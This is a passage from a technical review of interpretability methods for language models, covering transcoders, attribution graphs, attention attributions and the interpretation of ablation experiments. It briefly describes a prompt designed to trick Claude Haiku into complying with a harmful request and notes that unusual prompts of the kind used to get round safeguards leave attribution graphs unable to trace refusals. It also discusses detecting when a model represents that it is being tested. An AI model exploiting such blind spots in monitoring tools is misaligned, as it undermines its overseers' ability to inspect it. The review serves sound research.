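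This is good evidence that Gemma has a general way of choosing the verb form and that these features can change it. A made-up licence can't be in the training data, so memory of the text can't explain the second result. This is weaker evidence that Gemma relies on the same mechanism when it completes the real licence, because pushing the model's state toward another verb form could change the word even if the original prediction came from memory. The features also missed 9 of the 20 lists, so their label is broader than what they respond to.

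Lange and colleagues admit that the CLT may be right about the licence. Gemma might really look up the word, and the PLT might have invented the intermediate steps. Olah's absolute-value model gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, because the transcoder that went wrong there was a single-layer one. A PLT can misrepresent what happens inside a layer, even though it can't skip one. In response to the criticism that the CLT had merely missed one feature on one prompt, one of the researchers said that the loss function makes such omissions systematic and that they were working on more cases.

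### Better scores do not settle it

We can't choose between the two kinds of transcoder by comparing their replacement scores. In their joint post, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues preferred CLTs to PLTs largely because CLTs had better scores at the same sparsity. But the lookup table in the XOR network would get a perfect score, because the score fully counts a shortcut made of features.

Different measures of how well a replacement model matches the original can disagree. The joint post describes further training that brought the outputs of a replacement model for GPT-2 closer to the original's, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but made the replacement score slightly worse, from 0.723 to 0.705. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only some of the original neurons in each MLP and trained a linear map to correct the result. Their version matched the model's predictions better than transcoders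 did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

Searching for small circuits that still perform well can mislead in the same way, even without a transcoder. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports tests on models trained to have few nonzero weights, in which the method for pruning a model to a small circuit could produce one that was not present in the original model.

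Addition is a less clear-cut case. Kantamneni and Tegmark had earlier found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition instead contain lookup features, such as _6 + _9. Lindsey and colleagues write in the joint post that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry.

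A graph may use many small features to approximate a curve. If the approximation is accurate, the graph describes the right mechanism, though clumsily. Ameisen and colleagues regard their addition features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the helix method. Olah distinguishes a description's faithfulness from its simplicity in such cases.

### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

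Some researchers doubt that unfaithfulness is a problem in itself. A single layer could compute XOR correctly, so it may seem unimportant that the graph shows one step instead of two. One critic of the XOR result argued that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the network on inputs other than +1 and −1.

The simplified feature from the example fails that test. If $a = 1$, $b = -1$ and $c = -1$ stay the same but $d$ is set to 0.5, the real network gives $h = 0.5$ and $i = 0.5$. The sum inside the feature is 3.5, still above the threshold, so the feature writes 3.5/4 = 0.875 to $i$. A researcher who relied on the lookup table would predict the wrong value of $i$.

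One of the researchers behind the XOR network replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on every input. For example, two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly even if one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication. Someone who wants to know whether a model works through a problem or recalls the answer needs to know which steps it takes.

The disagreement shrinks if "predictions" includes predictions about interventions. On the original XOR input, the lookup table gives the right answer, but it implies that changing $e$ alone would leave $i$ unchanged. In the real network, setting $e$ to 0 changes the answer from true to false. The lookup table would therefore mislead an engineer who wanted to monitor or edit the model at that intermediate step, even on an ordinary input. The critic's standard may be enough for someone who only wants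 to predict outputs.

### Cutting the handoff between layers

We can distinguish a shortcut from a real direct effect by stopping a later layer from reading what an earlier one wrote, while leaving everything else in place. When we do this in the XOR network, the first layer still writes $e = 1$ and $h = 1$ to the residual stream, but the second-layer neuron receives zeros. It computes $\text{ReLU}(0 - 1) = 0$, so the answer is no longer 1. If the CLT graph had been right, the answer would have stayed at 1, because the path in that graph doesn't pass through $e$ or $h$.

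Removing the second-layer neuron is less informative, because the answer disappears whether the neuron was transforming the first layer's results or using the original inputs directly. Only cutting its connection to the first layer distinguishes these two possibilities.

For the MIT licence, a researcher would cut the connection from the middle-layer features for "and/or" and software licences to the later features for "sell". The "sell" features should become much weaker if the PLT graph is right, but stay active if the CLT graph is right, because the first layers would feed them directly. Lange and colleagues cut this kind of connection only in the XOR network, where it is easy because every value has its own direction in the residual stream. In a language model, concepts overlap, so a researcher would first have to find the direction that carries the intermediate result. Using a transcoder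 to find it would bring back some of the uncertainty that the test is meant to remove.

A partial drop in the signal will also be hard to interpret. If two layers compute parts of the same feature independently, cutting the connection between them should change nothing. If the second layer amplifies what the first one wrote, the cut will weaken the signal without eliminating it, but a partly used shortcut could have the same effect. Lange and colleagues suggest also comparing the directions a layer reads and writes. A layer that writes in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one it reads is computing something new, such as Denmark from Copenhagen, rather than amplifying its input.

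### Changing how CLTs are trained

Lange and colleagues consider the most promising remedy to be adding up the lengths of a feature's decoders instead of taking the length of the joined vector. A feature with nine decoders of length 1 would then count as 9, the same as nine separate features. They had not trained a CLT this way. Someone who tried it informally on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The decoder lengths varied more, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to choose.

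The tanh may be part of the reason. If it is applied to the sum over decoders, a feature with nine decoders gets a penalty of $\tanh(9)$, almost exactly 1, while nine separate features get a total penalty of about 6.85. Removing the shortcut's advantage would require applying the tanh to each decoder separately, or using a penalty that doesn't level off.

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, for example five. This would rule out the longest jumps, and training would take much less compute. The joint post lists whether CLTs would perform as well under such a limit as an open question. The limit would not have helped in the XOR network, because the skipped step there is in the next layer.

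One could also penalise large differences in the number of active features between layers, but a layer may have few active features because it does little. TopK with the same quota in every layer already forces the numbers to be equal. Zhuo and colleagues found that this gave a lower replacement score than their flexible version, 0.577 against 0.617, but they did not test which version came closer to the steps Qwen takes.

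## Which parts of the computation does a graph leave out?

Graphs leave out computation that the transcoder failed to capture, features that stayed off, and the reasons attention heads attended where they did. The step that explains the answer may therefore be missing even when every step in the graph is real. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published case studies from these successes, and say that even there they describe only a small fraction of Haiku's mechanisms.

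### Computation the transcoder missed

An error node has no incoming edges, so nobody can trace a path back past it. The replacement and completeness scores of Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph depends on such nodes. Both scores use the same backward walk as the influence score. Prompt tokens have no incoming edges either, so the walk has to end at a token or an error node. The replacement score is the probability that it ends at a token.

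The completeness score looks at each step separately. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from error nodes, and $I_t$ is the node's influence on the output, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

where the sums run over feature and output nodes, and an output node's probability counts as its influence.

Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from feature B, B gets 90% from feature A, and A gets 90% from a token, with errors supplying the rest. Completeness is 0.9, because every node gets 90% of its input from something other than errors. The replacement score is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, because a walk has to avoid errors at all three steps. In a chain of ten such steps, completeness would still be 0.9, but the replacement score would be about 0.35.

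For the prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the CLT and PLT graphs, each made with 10 million features, have nearly the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). If the average paths were as long as on the capital-city analogy, 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs, we would expect replacement scores of about $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the measured ones. This calculation is rough because the path lengths come from another prompt, but it suggests that the CLT scores higher mainly because its paths have fewer steps, whether or not the underlying model takes fewer steps too.

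Without error nodes, even the full set of features reproduced the underlying model's top token only about half the time, and pruning removes more of the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues score a pruned graph in their joint post, they add each deleted node's output to the error node at the same layer and position, so it counts as unexplained. For the prompt about the "International Advanced Security Group", Ameisen and colleagues report that completeness falls from 0.87 in the 236-node graph to 0.70 at the default setting and 0.58 in the smallest graph. A reader can restore pruned nodes by changing the threshold, but explaining the computation in an error node requires a better transcoder.

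Error nodes can hide the whole explanation. In the graph for one unusually spelled request, which the model refused, almost all the nodes on the prompt's tokens were error nodes. The graph had refusal features at the end of the prompt, but the researchers couldn't trace them back to the words that had triggered them. They think the CLT did badly because the text was so unlike typical prompts. This is a serious weakness for safety research, since people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose.

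A mechanism can also seem absent from the model because the CLT has no features for it. Haiku sometimes activates features for a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends in that word, but Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku didn't plan the other poems, or the CLT had no features for the words Haiku planned. The graphs can't show which explanation is correct.

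Larger transcoders leave less unexplained, though with diminishing returns. The training text also affects what is left out. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining data, the general text a model learns from first, had very few refusal features.

Researchers can also test the MLP outputs directly, without the transcoder. They could run the model on a harmless request with similarly odd spelling and copy its MLP outputs into the run on the refused request, one layer and position at a time. If copying an output weakened the refusal features, the original output there must have carried something the refusal depended on. This would show where the missing computation happens, but not what it represents.

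### Features that stayed off

A graph normally includes only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they studied why Haiku sometimes makes up facts and sometimes replies that it doesn't know.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku responded with an apology for finding no record of him. In the graph, sports features promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. Features active in any conversation between a user and an assistant feed directly into this group, so it seems to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names, such as Batkin's, strengthen it further.

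When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, Haiku answered "Basketball". They hypothesised that features for known people and known answers had switched off the "can't answer" features.

A standard graph for "Basketball" leaves out features that are off, because they have no influence on the output. A researcher who already suspects that such a feature matters can add it to the graph and compute the edges into it, but it is hard to know which of Haiku's 30 million features to add.

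Lindsey and colleagues solved this by comparing the two prompts. The "can't answer" features were active for Batkin and either inactive or weaker for Jordan, which made them candidates for suppression. The researchers then traced the inputs to these features on the Jordan prompt and found negative edges from known-answer and known-entity features, which got their input from Michael Jordan features.

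Interventions confirmed part of this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer and known-entity features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to cause a refusal, which is unexpected if those features promote "can't answer". The interventions also required strengths well above the features' normal activations. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

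The same features helped explain a mistake that Haiku made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them substantially, the "can't answer" features became stronger and Haiku eventually refused to answer. Haiku seems to have treated a familiar name as a sign that it knew the answer. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, Haiku said that it couldn't name one, and the known-answer features were off. Activating those features made Haiku invent a paper.

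Comparing prompts works only if the researcher thinks of the right comparison. One alternative is to look at the virtual weights between all pairs of features, regardless of the prompt. But many large virtual weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together:

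$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and target, $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight between them, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. If the source always switches the target off, the two are never active together, so the product $a_i a_j$ is always 0 and so is the filtered weight. The filter therefore removes the connections that suppress their targets most effectively, along with the meaningless ones.

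Ameisen and colleagues suggest another search method, ablating active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones switch on. In their joint post later in 2025, Lindsey and colleagues still listed how to find important suppressive edges as an open question.

### What the heads copied, but not why

Ameisen and colleagues say that freezing the attention patterns makes their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

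For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph, edges lead from "Sally" features on the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the output. The graph shows that Haiku copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, but not why it copied that word instead of another.

Researchers had already explained this kind of copying in small models, using what they call induction heads. When the model reads "Sally", one head copies information from the previous token, so the "Sally" position also records that "Aunt" came before it. When the model reaches the second "Aunt", another head looks for a position that follows an earlier "Aunt", finds "Sally", and copies it. The QK circuits determine where both heads look, and the graph leaves these circuits out.

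The graph for a multiple-choice question has the same problem. The researchers asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B", and the graph traced this to "B" features on the letter in front of 1945, but it did not show how Haiku picked the right year. The researchers searched manually and found three features that are active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features played a crucial role. The researchers could only guess how the features directed attention to "B".

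Leaving out attention can also reverse the apparent effect of a feature. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt designed to trick Haiku into complying with a harmful request. Haiku started to comply, then began to refuse at the start of a new sentence. In the graph, "new sentence" features appeared to help trigger this change. When the researchers set these features to zero with attention frozen, Haiku mostly dropped the "However" that had opened its refusal and refused directly. When they let attention respond, Haiku continued complying. The features seem to matter for the refusal mainly through attention, which the graph doesn't trace.

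### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) introduced QK attributions to fill this gap. Earlier work, such as *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), had examined how features from sparse autoencoders contribute to attention. The new method also connects these contributions to the edges of an attribution graph.

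A head computes a score for each pair of positions. The query position is where the head brings information, and the key position is where the information might come from. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual-stream vectors at these positions, the score is

$$s(q,k) = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix made from the head's weights. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder at each layer and use it to write each vector as a sum of features, a constant bias $b$, and an error $e$:

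$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + e$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its decoder vector. Multiplying out the two sums gives a separate number for every pair of features:

$$s(q,k) = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{(q)} a_j^{(k)}\; v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms with } b \text{ and } e$$

The numbers add up exactly to the score, and researchers sort them by size to find the pairs that matter most. Suppose a feature at the second "Aunt" has activation 2, a feature at "Sally" for the name of an aunt or uncle has activation 1.5, and the weight between them is 1.2. This pair adds 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6 to the score. If all the other terms together add 0.4, the score for "Sally" is 4.

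How much the head attends to "Sally" depends on the scores at other positions as well as on its own score of 4. The head turns its scores into attention weights with softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If the only other position has a score of 1, "Sally" gets 95% of the attention, but if that position has a score of 5, "Sally" gets only 27%, even though the contributions to its own score are the same. A full explanation must also cover why the competing positions scored lower. Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions at those positions too, but they have no automatic way to find the important negative ones.

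The number of feature pairs is also a problem. If 100 features are active at each position, one attention head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

To explain why a head attended somewhere, we first need to know which heads carried a given edge. These heads are hard to identify in a transcoder graph because an edge may span many layers. At each layer, the signal can stay in the residual stream or pass through any one of the heads. With 16 heads per layer and five layers in between, there are $17^5$, or about 1.4 million, possible routes, not counting the different positions a route can pass through.

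Kamath and colleagues avoid this by putting autoencoder features at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. The part of an edge that head $h$ contributes, its head loading, is then

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{T}\, O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the source and target features, $p_s$ and $p_t$ their positions, and $O_h V_h$ the head's OV circuit. The loading is large if the head attends strongly from the target's position to the source's and copies the source feature in a form that matches the target.

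Unlike transcoders, autoencoders don't replace the MLPs, so an edge that passes through an MLP isn't linear and may hold only for very small changes around the prompt. The researchers accept this drawback because the two alternatives they tried, replacing attention layers or adding features for their outputs, led to larger reconstruction errors and graphs dominated by error nodes.

### What QK attributions recovered

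Kamath and colleagues found both steps of the induction mechanism in the "Aunt Sally" example. At "Sally", features for first names matched features for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", so the heads copied "Aunt" information onto "Sally". At the second "Aunt", the heads used two heuristics at once, attending to names in general and to the names of aunts or uncles in particular.

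To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only where the selected heads read them as keys. Everything the heads copied from "Sally" stayed available. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead. This is good evidence that the features affect where the heads attend, because the intervention changed nothing else directly. But the researchers had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, so other heads probably take over when some stop attending.

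On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to positions with "correct answer" features. The heads did this to some extent in every context, but more strongly when Haiku was about to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers suppressed these features on option B and added them to A or C, and report that the results supported this mechanism. They still couldn't explain how Haiku had recognised 1945 as correct. The graph suggested that features for 1945 and for the end of the war combine to produce the "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid the details.

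The method also revealed a mechanism the researchers hadn't expected. Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence for their guess that Haiku first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the stated one. In both graphs, the features that led to the answer got strong inputs from similar features on "banana", so the inputs alone couldn't explain why the answers differed.

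The difference was in which heads carried those inputs. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does when it doesn't. On the "yellow" question, the researchers suppressed a yellow feature and added a red one in these heads' queries. Attention to "banana" fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 is 23.

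A further check used the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which don't depend on the autoencoder's features and indicate whether a head tends to give similar vectors high or low scores. They were mostly positive for the first group and mostly negative for the second, as we would expect if the first group detects a match and the second a mismatch.

### Work on attention since then

QK attributions explain one attention score at a time, so it is easy to infer too general a rule from them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for studying heads across many texts, describes a head in Haiku that connects the two tokens of a year. Haiku splits 1776 into "1" and "776", for example, and the head attends from "776" to "1". On individual examples, the QK attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggested that the head does this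 for all years from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

The researchers also re-examined the attention head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In a few examples, it attended to whatever the model had marked as relevant, such as the label in a sentiment-classification task, and copied it. Their best guess is that the head has a single general function, but they have not described it precisely enough to test this.

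Another of their examples shows why looking at attention patterns alone is not enough. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written Zambia features onto that "a", and the later head seems to respond when two places don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to the "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

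Other groups are trying to make attention easier to explain. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space in which queries and keys interact into a few directions with a clear meaning, instead of listing pairs of autoencoder features. They found such directions for categories of meaning and for binding, which is how a model keeps track of which items belong together.

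*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to far fewer positions. On ten pruned attribution graphs, accounting for 90% of the attention behind an edge took on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model. These explanations are simpler, but they describe the retrained model, and attention in the original GPT-2 may have different causes.

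Outside Anthropic, Neuronpedia has graphs with attention features for Qwen3-1.7B, which list the query and key features that contribute most to where each attention feature attends. But freezing attention is still common. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) keeps attention patterns fixed in the attribution graphs it uses to study models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Such graphs can show how much a passage contributed to an answer, but not why the model attended to that passage rather than to a better one.

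## What does an intervention result prove, and which further experiments settle the ambiguities?

When Kamath and colleagues stopped some of Haiku's attention heads from attending to "Sally", other heads probably took over. Such compensation makes intervention results hard to interpret, because a feature can matter on a prompt even if removing it doesn't change the output. A feature that hardly mattered can also change the output if researchers change its activation enough.

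### When an ablation changes nothing

Suppose a model can reach an answer by either of two paths, P and Q, and each carries a signal of 1. A later MLP combines them and raises the answer's logit by

$$4\,\big[\text{ReLU}(P+Q) - \text{ReLU}(P+Q-1)\big]$$

When paths P and Q both work, the output is 4 × (2 − 1) = 4. Ablating only P leaves it at 4 × (1 − 0) = 4, as does ablating only Q. It falls to 0 only if both are ablated. An attribution graph would give each path half of the influence, but ablating either one alone has no effect. A researcher who tested them one at a time would therefore reject both, although together they produce the whole effect.

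P and Q are redundant because both were active before the intervention, whereas in self-repair the second path becomes active only after the first is removed. Suppose a backup R has the value ReLU(1 − P), and P and R together add 4 × (P + R) to the answer's logit. On the unaltered prompt, P is 1 and R is 0, so R doesn't appear in the graph. Setting P to 0 raises R to 1, so the logit doesn't change.

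Removing both paths lowers the logit whether the second path is redundant or a backup. To distinguish the two cases, we remove P and hold the other path at its value on the unaltered prompt. The redundant Q stays at 1 and the logit doesn't change, whereas the backup R stays at 0 and the logit falls by 4.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues found self-repair in GPT-2 small on a task called indirect object identification, in which the model should complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the correct name, and eight backup heads take over mainly when researchers ablate those three. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, notes that rankings computed on the intact model may give such backups little weight. The same applies to the influence score in an attribution graph, which is also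 computed on the intact model.

Freezing attention patterns also suppresses some self-repair, because a backup head can't start attending to a new position. An ablation may therefore look more damaging than it would in the freely running model.

### How few connections matter individually

Senthil Kumar measured how often a single connection is necessary, using four tasks and eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The method repeatedly prunes connections between attention heads and MLPs, and trains a small add-on so that the model can still do the task with the remaining connections. To test a remaining connection, Senthil Kumar replaced what it carried with its value on a similar prompt that has a different answer. A connection counted as individually necessary if this lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points.

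The median share of necessary connections was between 2.5% and 15%, depending on the task. In circuits of equal accuracy taken from the unmodified models, the median was 0%. But the models relied on the circuits as a whole. On indirect object identification, cutting every connection in the condensed circuit reduced median accuracy from 99% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Cutting the same number of random connections left median accuracy at 98%.

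Some of the connections with no individual effect were unnecessary. Of 19 circuits small enough to test every subset of connections, 11 had no smaller subset that still did the task, but in the most redundant circuit, 3 of the 12 connections were enough. Other connections mattered only in combination. Senthil Kumar ablated every pair of connections in 48 runs, and in each run at least one pair had a joint effect that differed from the sum of its separate effects. A typical connection interacted with about seven others.

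We can't apply these percentages directly to attribution graphs, because graph nodes are much smaller than a whole head or MLP and the condensed circuits come from models that further training has changed. The percentages also depend on the 5-point threshold, since removing a connection can reduce the model's confidence without lowering its accuracy. Still, they show that a single null result is weak evidence against a path. Ameisen and colleagues also consider strict necessity too narrow a standard, because they often see several mechanisms contribute to an output in parallel.

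### Large doses

Positive results can also be hard to interpret, partly because the intervention may be much larger than the feature's original activation. In the acronym example, the "say _A" feature had a clear effect on "DAG" only when set to −5 times its original value. If its activation is $a$, removing the feature changes the activation by $-a$, reversing it by $-2a$, and setting it to −5 times its value by $-6a$. If the logit responds in proportion and removal lowers it by 0.2, the −5 intervention lowers it by 1.2. The drop of 1.2 shows that the model's later layers respond to this feature's direction. But to explain the answer, we need the feature's contribution on this prompt, which is only 0.2.

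The response may not be proportional either, because the researchers set "say _A" to a negative value. Transcoder features are never negative, so no text could produce that value.

It helps to test a series of doses, multiplying the feature's original value by 1, which changes nothing, then by 0.5, 0 and negative numbers. If the logit falls steadily from the start, the feature was contributing and the larger doses only magnify its effect. If the logit stays flat down to −3 and then drops suddenly, other features may have made up for the loss until it became too large, or the dose may have damaged the model's computation in general. Giving the same dose to random features in the same layers helps distinguish these explanations, because general damage should appear with them too.

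Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need strong interventions because their interventions miss part of each mechanism. To test this, we could look for missed features with the same role, add them to the group, and set the whole group to zero. If they are right, the output should change without any feature being set to a negative value.

### Choosing the best layer afterwards

Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. This makes it easier for an unimportant feature to pass. Suppose an unrelated feature has a 5% chance of producing a convincing effect in any one range. If a researcher tries 17 ranges and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them looks convincing is

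$$1 - 0.95^{17} \approx 0.58$$

Real ranges overlap, so their results are not independent and the true figure would be lower, though still above 5%. The researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the range from the graph before running the test, or by choosing it on one prompt and testing it on another. The researcher can also search for the best range for random features and compare that result with the best result for the features being tested.

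Controls can test the hypothesis as well as the choice of components. In the indirect-object task, certain heads are thought to steer the model away from the repeated name. Senthil Kumar swapped the information these heads carry between pairs of prompts. The answer flipped as predicted in 64.5% of pairs in the unmodified model and 93% in the condensed circuit. It flipped in 3% of pairs for a random set of the same size, and never for a sham hypothesis. These controls make it unlikely that the answer flipped merely because the disturbance was large.

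### Which members of a group did the work?

Researchers usually alter a whole supernode at once, so a successful test supports the claimed role of the group but not of each member. For example, when the company Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 with those neurons removed and 0.91 with 18 random neurons removed instead.

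*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a similar experiment on three smaller models, designed to find out how much of such a group is necessary. Each question required two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons per question and set them to the values they have when the model answers only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Changing random neurons never had this effect.

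With 12 neurons there are only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the right answer started with a small lead, occurring in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was less than 4 logits and 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose this dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming on new questions.

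A group of 12 can pass a test that 4 of its members would have passed alone. Testing every subset is impractical for larger groups, since a group of 30 has more than a billion subsets, but removing members one at a time and in pairs would identify many of those the group doesn't need to pass.

### The type of ablation can change the verdict

Removing a component can mean setting its output to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt. Suppose a component outputs 6 on this prompt and 5 on average. Setting the output to zero takes away 6, but setting it to the average takes away only the 1 that is particular to this prompt. If the model needs the 5 on every prompt of this kind, the zero test will make the component look essential, while the average test may make it look irrelevant.

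*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how much such choices matter for the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the gap between the full model's scores for the right and wrong names when they set everything outside the circuit to average values. Miller and colleagues varied the replacement values, the token positions, and whether they ablated components or the connections between them. Depending on these choices, the result ranged from below 0%, where the circuit scored the wrong name higher, to above 100%, where the gap in favor of the right name was larger than in the full model.

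They also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew its mechanism. At each position, the program outputs the share of earlier characters that are "x". One attention head needs each token's position, which it gets through a connection from the input. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's signal with the one from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the signal to zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection seem essential. The type of ablation therefore determines whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task, and Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be called correct for a set of prompts until someone specifies that type.

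A newer experiment shows that setting neurons to zero can be misleading in a trained model. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the same neurons also reduced the lead on new questions. These results would usually count as convincing causal evidence.

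Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other questions about capitals, and the lead hardly changed. Those values were nearly the same for every question, typically deviating by 0.12 from an average size of about 2.5. The neurons seem to supply a constant signal that the model needs for all these questions, and there is no evidence that they carry information specific to Paris. The random control couldn't reveal this, because random neurons don't supply that signal.

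Most transcoder features are inactive on most text, so zero is a more natural value for them than for neurons. But some features are active on every prompt of a certain kind. Haiku, for example, has features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant. Setting those to zero raises the same problem.

Swapping values between prompts can also give ambiguous results. In the two-step questions, Yavuz also gave the neurons their values from an unrelated two-step question. This typically removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead, so much of the original effect may have come from removing the right values rather than supplying Simba's. Getting a specific new answer is stronger evidence than losing the old one. With the matching values, the logit of the intermediate answer rose by a median of 4.1, while that of the right answer fell by 3.7. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento"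 is also convincing because simply disturbing the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had swapped in.

### When several explanations pass the same tests

In the example with paths P and Q, a circuit with only P gives the right output, and so does one with only Q. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but neither is complete, because the model still works when we remove either one alone. A researcher who checks faithfulness and completeness will therefore include both paths in the circuit.

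An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given set of criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues tested whether explanations are identifiable, using networks so small that they could list every candidate. They found many explanations that met the field's own criteria. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

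Interventions can nevertheless distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small recurrent networks that had all learned to tell, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The researchers copied the values of some hidden units from a run on one input into a run on another, and looked for the smallest set of units that made the network give the first input's answer more than 90% of the time. This set contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

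For language models, the evidence on how much the ambiguity matters is mixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), changing the input text while keeping the task the same produced different but functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), varying defensible choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable. Interchangeable circuits differ mostly in which parts they list. When two circuits are not interchangeable, their predictions differ somewhere, and an experiment at that point can rule one of them out.

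Attribution graphs add another source of ambiguity, the choice of units. Arora and colleagues ran the Dallas experiment on neurons, and the intermediate step through Texas appeared there as well as with features, which supports the step. But if neurons and features both pass the test, it can't establish that either is the right unit for describing the computation.

Labels can be ambiguous in the same way. Šekrst and Geld discuss a method that translates a model's internal states into English. Researchers used it to detect when a model represents that someone is testing it. They steered the model towards and away from this state and made prompts more realistic, and their measure moved as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that the measure would have moved the same way if the state instead represented that the prompt looked artificial. More steering of the same kind wouldn't resolve this. We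 would need prompts for which the two labels imply different results, such as an artificial-looking request that is plainly not a test.

### Measuring how much passes through a middle step

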